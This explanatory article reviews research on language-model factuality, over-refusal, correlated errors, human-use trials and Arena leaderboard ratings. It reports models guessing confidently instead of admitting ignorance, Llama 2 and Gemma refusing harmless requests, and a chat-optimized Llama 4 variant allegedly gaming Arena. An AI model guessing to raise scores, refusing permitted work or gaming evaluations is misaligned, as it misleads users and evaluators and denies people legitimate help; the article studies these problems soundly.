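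OpenAI's SimpleQA test confirms that GPT-4o seldom declined to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer. GPT-4o got 38.2% right, declined 1.0% and got 60.8% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35.0%, and it got fewer right (28.9%) but also fewer wrong (36.1%). The paper includes no Llama model.

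The error rates are high because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. An ordinary user's questions would be easier.

Wei and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in each answer. The models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated their confidence. When the researchers asked the same question 100 times, the answers that came up most often were also more likely to be right.

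### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

Published hallucination rates can be hard to interpret because researchers divide by different things. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers, which gives 45% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 405B on the short questions. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all answers that were not fully correct. This measure, which is close to one that Zhou and colleagues used, estimates how often a model answers when it doesn't know. By that definition, the same results give about 91% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama.

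Artificial Analysis uses its definition in a test of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told each model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Their main score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, so declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points, and a wrong answer cancels out a right one.

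Only three of the 36 models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) scored above zero. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it was wrong on about half of all questions. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the less knowledgeable but more cautious models. Its hallucination rate was 51%, one of the lowest at the time, and it outscored newer models that did much better on general benchmarks.

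Newer models have since combined knowledge with caution. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on this version, far above the top score of 4.8 in 2025, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

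Those tests don't allow web searches, which many chatbots now use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that GPT-4o still made factual errors when it could search. About 12.9% of its claims were incorrect, and 20.6% of its replies contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, those figures were 4.5% and 4.8%.

### Why models guess

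*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of fabrication by both families. The researchers asked several chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each gave a plausible title, year and university, but neither got the title or year right.

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pre-training. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can't reliably work out one it has seldom seen. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but they argue that this often fails because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

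Under that rule, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining earns zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that declines, and developers who tune their models to raise benchmark scores will tend to produce models that guess.

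If a wrong answer loses t points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − t(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t/(1 + t). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with nine points, only if it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty, because they think a few separate hallucination tests will not outweigh all the other benchmarks.

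Some tests even ask for guesses. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* uses a prompt that describes the exercise as "a guessing game, not a test", with no penalty for mistakes. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model knows, but the accuracy score can't be used to tell whether the model would admit ignorance to an ordinary user.

The incentive to guess can't fully explain the difference between the families. Meta and OpenAI reported many of the same benchmarks, yet Llama 3.1 405B declined more than half of the Wikipedia questions and GPT-4o declined almost none. Developers evidently have some control over how often their models decline. Penalties for wrong answers can also reward models that decline too often. A model that declined every question in the 2025 Artificial Analysis test would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36.

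### Refusing harmless requests

The Llama 2 chat models were known for a different kind of avoidance, called over-refusal. They refused requests that only sounded dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process, which means to stop a program. Over-refusal is a side effect of safety training. Meta had used safety examples, human feedback and context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a safety instruction came before every prompt.

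Over-refusal wastes the user's time rather than misleading them, and the user always notices it. It may not show up on a factual benchmark, because few exam questions sound dangerous. Zhou and colleagues counted both ethical refusals and admissions of ignorance as avoidance, so excessive caution can't be distinguished from useful caution in their totals.

A high refusal rate can be appropriate, because models should refuse some requests. *HALoGEN* (2025), a test of 14 models, found that Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all refused many of the requests they should have. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about equally factual when they answered, but GPT-4 was better at declining when it should. So two models with the same rate of false statements can differ in how well they handle questions that have no good answer.

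A test needs both requests a model should answer and requests it should decline to tell judgment from blanket caution. Google's Gemma models looked perfectly cautious about the invented medicines in HalluLens, but Bang and colleagues found that they also refused to discuss real medicines. Llama 3.1 8B treated only 13% of the invented things as real, but it also declined 83% of the answerable questions.

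*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests with and without solutions. On the 270 requests that no code could satisfy, 54% of responses contained code with no real basis and only 31% were refusals. Code Llama 7B, a small programming model from the Llama 2 generation, fabricated code in 90% of cases, compared with 23% for the best model, MiniMax-M3. On the requests that did have solutions, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses.

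### Answers in the wrong form

As Doubao's exam table showed, a program may reject an answer that a person would accept. Extra words can cause this, just as extra spaces can. If a shop's software is written to read the single word "refund", it may reject "Sure! This message is about a refund".

*Hatevolution* (2025), a study of hate-speech classification, measured a similar failure. It counted replies that did not follow the prompt's instruction, such as those that repeated it without giving a classification. GPT-4o failed on at least one sentence in 0.29% of sentence pairs and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 1.47%, but five of the 14 models failed in at least 10% of pairs. The 7B version of DeepSeek LLM, an early open-weight model, failed in almost 99%.

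A company that processed 1,000 such pairs would have to handle about three failures at GPT-4o's rate and 100 at a 10% rate. The study calls these replies hallucinations, though most researchers would call them instruction failures, because the model has not necessarily stated anything false.

Most of these problems occurred in small or old models, so the problems are weak evidence that the GPT-4 and Llama families differ. In Meta's own 2024 comparison, Llama 3.1 405B scored three points higher than GPT-4o on following instructions that a program could check. Llama 2 70B's score of 2.8% on one exam may reflect a format problem, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

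A format failure often does less harm than a wrong fact. If the software checks each reply, it can reject a badly formatted one and request another, which usually works unless the same input causes the failure every time. Format failures do the most harm when the program accepts the wrong part of a reply. If a model writes "It could be A, but the answer is C" and the software takes the first capital letter that stands alone, it records A without any warning.

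### Different models, the same wrong answer

People sometimes ask a second model to check the first, which works best if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from the MMLU exam. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time.

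Results were similar for a larger set of 349 models on harder questions, with 42% agreement compared with about 13% expected by chance. Related models agreed especially often. When Llama 3.1 70B and a Llama 3.2 model built on it to handle images were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But using models from different companies did not eliminate shared errors, because the more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed.

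Faulty questions probably account for some of this. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the exam, and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. The original MMLU has faulty questions too, and good models would naturally agree with one another where the key is wrong.

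That may exaggerate the similarity of the best models, but it doesn't fully account for it. Near-unanimous wrong answers were rare in the 37-model study. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors when rating how well résumés matched job descriptions. That task has no answer key, so the models were compared with a human rating, which is also a matter of opinion.

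Checking one model's answers against another's catches fewer mistakes when the two share errors. Suppose two models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong, and a person investigates only when they disagree. If the errors are unrelated, both models will be wrong on about one question in 100, and they will choose the same wrong option in a third of those cases, so about one wrong answer in 300 questions gets through.

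Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, and that the models give the same wrong answer to 60% of those. Three wrong answers per 100 questions then pass the check, nine times as many. The check still catches seven of the first model's ten errors, but a person who relies on agreement will accept 88 answers, including the three wrong ones.

Shared errors also distort benchmarks that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the key for grading other models. This judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated weaker models, particularly those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. A judge should do better when it has a reliable answer or document to compare with. Checks that do not depend on a model's memory,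 such as running the code or opening the cited source, should also do better.

Adding more models to a majority vote doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer didn't always win the vote.

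## Trials in which ordinary people use the models

In nearly all the tests so far, researchers wrote the prompt and scored the model's reply. In everyday use, a person decides what to tell the model, reads the reply and chooses what to believe. A few trials have measured accuracy at the end of that process.

### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two scenarios and imagined being the patient. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). All included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

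Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one of those conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group. Command R+ searched the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Chatbot users did not know which model they had. The Llama 3 model was presumably the 70B version, although one caption in the paper lists it as 80B, a size Meta never released.

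Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to each model and collected 600 answers to each question.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model named a relevant condition during a conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Relevant conditions in a participant's answer, average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
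| Model alone: chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |

The models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but participants using any of the three models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did so more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and its lead over each chatbot group was statistically significant. Participants chose the right level of care about 43% of the time overall, with no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

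The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% may overstate the loss in accuracy, because the scoring favored longer lists, as in the study of hospital records, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level-of-care question does not have this problem, because everyone had to pick one option. GPT-4o scored 64.7% on that question when working alone, and no group of chatbot users scored above 44.2%.

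### The gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3

GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 on the level of care when the models were tested alone almost disappeared when people used them. The paper's significance tests imply that both models' users were within two points of the control group, so the two groups of users were at most three or four points apart. The margin of error on that difference is about six points, so the result is consistent with no gap but not with a 16-point gap.

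Llama 3 was better at naming conditions when tested alone, missing fewer than 1 in 100 while GPT-4o missed about 5 in 100. This advantage also disappeared when people used the models. GPT-4o's users named slightly more relevant conditions on average, but the intervals for the two groups overlap heavily.

A gap can shrink even if the models' advice stays as good as in the test. If people follow the model half the time and otherwise rely on their own judgment, a 16-point gap between two models becomes an 8-point gap between their users. If people also leave out facts that only the better model would have used well, the gap shrinks further.

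Users' opinions of the chatbots differed more than their results did. Bean and colleagues found that GPT-4o's users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family, for medical questions and in general. Llama 3's users were not significantly more willing than the control group, though the researchers did not compare the two models' users directly. People may prefer a model that has not given them better results, which matters for any ranking based on users' votes.

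### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and when they did, users often left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions users finally named, 38.7% were on the list. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users were not much better than chance at recognizing the relevant ones.

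Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

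The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In another, it recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two people given the hemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to rest in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, a typical warning sign of this kind of bleeding. That detail probably explains at least part of the difference in advice, although news reports emphasized the small difference in wording between a "terrible" headache and the "worst headache ever". GPT-4o still failed the first person, because it could have asked how the headache started.

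Some users recovered from a model's mistake. When Llama 3 misunderstood one person, they steered the conversation back and correctly identified a kidney stone as the cause of the pain. Thirty conversations show that all these things happen, but are too few to show how common each is or whether GPT-4o and Llama 3 differ.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, about the same conditions as the scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. In several cases, the model scored above 80%, while fewer than 20% of its users named a relevant condition.

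Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results across scenarios. This evidence is weaker because some scenarios had very few matching exam questions. The tinnitus scenario had six, so a single question changed the score by about 17 percentage points.

The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

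The simulation was poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When GPT-4o's simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing the level of care, its real users scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. A company that tested its medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have overestimated how well real users would do and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

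### The same task, whole or in pieces

People often reveal information gradually, which can lower a model's accuracy even if they eventually supply everything. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by giving 15 models the same 600 tasks in two ways. Either the model got the whole task in a single message, or a simulated user revealed at most one piece of it per turn.

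One task asks how long it will take a boy to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. When the task is split across several messages, the first asks only how long it will be until he is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages give the numbers one at a time.

Scores fell by 39% on average when the models received the task in pieces over several messages instead of all in one. This happened even though the models had more chances in the longer conversations, which counted as a success if any attempt was correct. Rewording the tasks was not the main cause, because the models kept about 95% of their original scores when they received all the pieces at once as a list.

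The first two columns below show a plain average of the published scores on six kinds of task. The other columns show the scores for two of those six.

| Model | All six, whole | All six, in pieces | Python code, whole | Python code, in pieces | Tool calls, whole | Tool calls, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 96.6 | 72.6 | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 44.6 | 88.4 | 61.3 | 96.1 | 65.0 |
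| Llama 4 Scout | 68.3 | 41.5 | 73.9 | 46.4 | 98.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 42.1 | 72.0 | 51.6 | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 24.5 | 27.4 | 21.7 | 82.9 | 45.5 |

Splitting tasks into pieces lowered every model's average considerably but did not always narrow the gaps between models. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama 3.3 70B shrank from 6.4 points to 2.5, and on tool calls GPT-4o went from one point ahead to six points behind. But GPT-4.1's lead over Llama 4 Scout hardly changed, going from 7.9 points to 7.5.

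Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times in each version to separate capability from reliability. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on a task, roughly its best case, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When tasks came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled, leaving about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same task.

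The measure accounts for some of that split. If a model solves a task in nine runs out of ten when it gets the whole task, and in five out of ten when it gets the task in pieces, its best run is correct in both cases, so all of the loss counts as unreliability. This is still the right description for a user, because the model can do the task but has become much less likely to.

Models failed mainly because they proposed a full solution too early, filled in missing facts with guesses, and then relied on that solution when the real facts arrived. Performance fell about as much for the two reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points on tasks given whole, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 on tasks given in pieces. Small differences early in a conversation can grow as it continues.

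Repeating all the facts in a final message made up only part of the loss from giving a task in pieces. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when it got the task in pieces, 76.6 when a final message repeated them, and 93.0 when it got the whole task at once. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and put everything in the first message.

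These conversations were simulated, and Bean's team had found simulated patients to be poor substitutes for people. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse, because real users may never supply all the facts. That happened in the medical trial, so splitting up a task can explain only part of the trial's results. Splitting up the task does fit the two conversations in which a model added wrong suggestions to a right one.

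Later work suggests that the problem can be reduced. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models, including Llama models, to answer a gradually revealed task as they would answer the whole one. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The researchers also note that the leading models of 2026 still did worse when a task was revealed gradually.

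### Objections to the medical trial

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the tested model and that newer ones were much better at health questions. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that the tested models were already so accurate that their medical knowledge would be hard to improve. He said "the problem was interaction with people".

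Mahdi's reply is convincing for naming conditions, where the models alone scored about 95%, but less so for choosing the level of care, where they averaged 56.3%. Newer models may also interact better with users. According to OpenAI's data, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. Bean had argued that chatbots should question patients as doctors do. It would take another trial with real users to find out whether the extra questions lead people to better decisions.

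A trial of a newer model, the chatbot DeepSeek, finished in July 2025. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* had 6,360 participants and compared DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine, according to Veeva, which lists clinical trials. Its results do not seem to be public yet. Mahdi's team plans to repeat its own study in other countries and languages and over time, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

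*AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on medical second opinions, describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning and a 2026 trial in which AI help did improve diagnosis. Even in the later trial, doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

The scenarios were also invented, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out. A real patient knows where it hurts and can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, but may also be frightened and describe the pain badly. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend more realistic tests once models succeed at these. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful as estimates for real patients, but the comparison with the control group is less affected because that group worked from the same scenarios.

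Participants received a flat £2.25, so some may not have tried very hard. Low effort alone can't explain why chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, who were paid the same. But it could have hidden a difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3, because people who barely read the replies will do about equally well with any model.

*AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026), written by three of the trial's researchers and a medical student, concludes that chatbots currently work best as secretaries, for jobs such as writing up notes. The trial supports the paper's warning about unsupervised medical advice, but it did not test the secretarial role and so is not evidence for it.

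### Trials outside medicine

The gap between the families also narrowed when people used the models. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer math, physics and moral reasoning questions from the MMLU exam with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, and paid a 10-cent bonus for each right answer. When the models got the full question on their own and could answer freely, GPT-4o led by 25 points. Its lead fell to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among people who first tried the question themselves.

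Users working with GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, they did worse than the model alone on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they sometimes noticed its mistakes.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user entering the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. Often the user had asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out a number needed to solve the problem.

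Unlike the medical participants, these people benefited from the chatbots. Among those who tried a question before using the chatbot, it helped correct 54% of wrong answers and turned only 10% of right answers wrong. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B by 16. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the much larger model was not clearly more helpful.

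The two trials' findings on the value of a chatbot probably differ because they compared it with different things. Bean's control group could search the web, while the ChatBench participants were supposed to work without outside tools. A chatbot can be much more useful than having no tools without being better than a search engine. ChatBench's MMLU questions were also multiple-choice, so users did not have to choose from an open-ended list of suggestions.

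Riedl and Weidmann found that people's skill at solving problems alone was only moderately related to their skill at solving them with AI. People who were better at inferring what information the model had benefited more from using it. The same model may therefore be more reliable for one person than for another, and tests of the model alone cannot measure that difference.

In a test closer to office work, model size made little difference to users' satisfaction. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Each person had the manual and an assistant, built on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B, that looked up passages in it. At every model size, people did significantly better than the assistant did on its own when it was given the original question once.

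They could also search the manual themselves, so the improvement did not come only from better conversations with the assistant. Participants rated the three versions about equally for usability and satisfaction, but the study had fewer than 40 people per version and could easily have missed a modest difference.

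## Public leaderboards and what moves them

In the medical trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots, even though GPT-4o had not improved their answers. Arena, the best-known public ranking of language models, is based on user opinions like these. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The research group LMSYS opened the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then Arena, and it is now a company. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

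### From votes to ratings

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports players. It gives each model a strength, written π, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A model of strength 16 should beat one of strength 9 in 16 votes out of 25, or 64%, and the model of strength 9 should beat one of strength 5 about as often. The formula predicts that the first model will beat the third 76% of the time, even if no visitor has compared them.

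The published ratings put these strengths on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected win rate against that model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The first ranking in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) used 4,700 votes on nine models. Meta's original LLaMA 13B had a rating of 932, and Alpaca 13B, a version that Stanford researchers had tuned to follow instructions, had 1008. Based on that 76-point difference, voters should have preferred Alpaca about 61% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−76/400)) ≈ 0.61.

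Those early ratings came from the Elo system, which adjusts both models' ratings after every vote, so the order of the votes affects the results. In December 2023, with 130,000 votes collected, LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model because it gave steadier ratings and more precise margins of error.

A rating describes a model only in relation to other models. A 50-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model's answers 57% of the time, but both models could be right on 95% of questions or on only 30%.

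### What a vote records

A vote records which of two answers one person preferred. In a battle published in LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), a user asked for an explanation of entropy using only words that start with "a" or "t". Llama 3 70B began with "What an intriguing inquiry!" and later used words such as "orderly". GPT-4 Turbo's first word was "Entropy". Both answers broke the rule, so a program that checked the instruction would have failed both. The user voted for Llama 3, which got a full win.

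Factual mistakes are harder to spot than a word that starts with the wrong letter, because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to. Zhou's participants often missed models' mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers and found that the raters were too lenient on those with factual errors.

Votes also don't record how much better one answer is than the other. A model that gives a slightly better answer nine times and a disastrous one the tenth time can win 90% of its battles against a duller model that is always right. It loses one vote for the disaster, the same as it would for a clumsy sentence. And because a voter normally sees each model answer once, the vote doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer again.

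Arena's prompts also reflect who uses the site and what it allows. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) notes that Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters and that its users are disproportionately software developers. A released set of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek but none that mentioned Chaucer.

### Llama 3 70B against GPT-4

Meta released Llama 3 70B on 18 April 2024, and within three weeks it was near the top of the English ranking. LMSYS looked into why users rated it level with much more expensive closed models. These are its results in votes that had a winner, with margins calculated from the number of votes:

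| Opponent | Votes | Llama 3 70B's win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, first preview | 349 | 50.7% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, second preview | 881 | 48.6% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, final version | 1,437 | 47.7% | 2.6 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,328 | 51.3% | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,620 | 50.1% | 2.4 points |

None of the five results differs clearly from 50%. In roughly another third of the battles, users declared a tie.

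The totals were even, but results differed widely between kinds of prompts. Llama 3 did better on open-ended requests such as brainstorming and writing than on anything except data processing, which had only 19 prompts. It did worst on math and translation. On open-ended creative requests such as "Write the first chapter of a novel", it won around 60% of the time.

LMSYS also had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt by how many of seven criteria it met, including specificity, domain knowledge and the need for technical accuracy. Llama 3's win rate against the leading models fell from 50% or more on prompts that met few criteria to about 40% on prompts that met most. About 27% of the battles in a sample counted as hard.

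So the rating depended on what visitors asked. Suppose Llama 3 won 55% of votes on easy prompts and 42% on hard ones. If 27% of prompts were hard, it would win 51.5% of votes overall and lead by about 10 rating points. If 60% were hard, it would win 47.2% and trail by about 20, with no change to either model. The overall rank would have misled someone who uses a chatbot mainly for calculations, but it might have been about right for a novelist.

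Tone was less strongly linked to winning. Llama 3's answers were more excited, positive, friendly and conversational than its opponents', according to GPT-3.5's ratings and a count of answers with exclamation points. These traits were only slightly more common in the battles it won than in those it lost, and the difference was especially small for friendliness and positivity. A friendly tone may suit creative requests, which Llama 3 won more often anyway, so the analysis can't show that tone won votes. LMSYS ruled out duplicate prompts and repeat voters as explanations for the results, which barely changed when it removed the duplicates or limited the influence of people who voted many times.

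### Adjusting for length and formatting

Long answers with headings and bullet points tend to win votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate this effect from the quality of the content by adding four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each feature gets its own coefficient, much as each model gets its own strength. If longer answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the length coefficient accounts for this advantage, and the models' ratings no longer include it.

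The calculation uses relative differences, (A − B)/(A + B), so a 20-token gap counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled the features by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, an advantage of about 43 rating points.

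These are the ranks before and after the adjustment:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 7 → 6 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, final version | 11 → 9 | 9 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, second preview | 17 → 13 | 15 → 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, first preview | 16 → 11 | 11 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

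LMSYS's figures show Llama 3.1 405B keeping the same rank across all prompts combined and rising one place on hard prompts, though LMSYS wrote that it rose "substantially". Models in the GPT-4 family moved more, with the older Turbo models rising and GPT-4o mini falling.

Before the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B were tied for sixth place. After it, Llama ranked five places ahead. The adjusted ranking better matches their results on the simple questions that Vendrow's team had cleaned of mistakes, where GPT-4o mini made more than three times as many errors as Llama. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that presentation had raised GPT-4o mini's rank in the raw votes.

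The adjustment can also remove too much. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a math problem longer and more likely to be right, so the length coefficient absorbs some real quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomized trials. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes how Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, though none of these corrections measures whether an answer is true.

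### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. It announced an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that this score put Maverick in second place.

Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, and users soon noticed that the downloadable model was different. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Heise notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid testing a customized model, and Meta had labeled the model "Experimental" on the site.

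Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users reported to services that had not yet set the model up properly.

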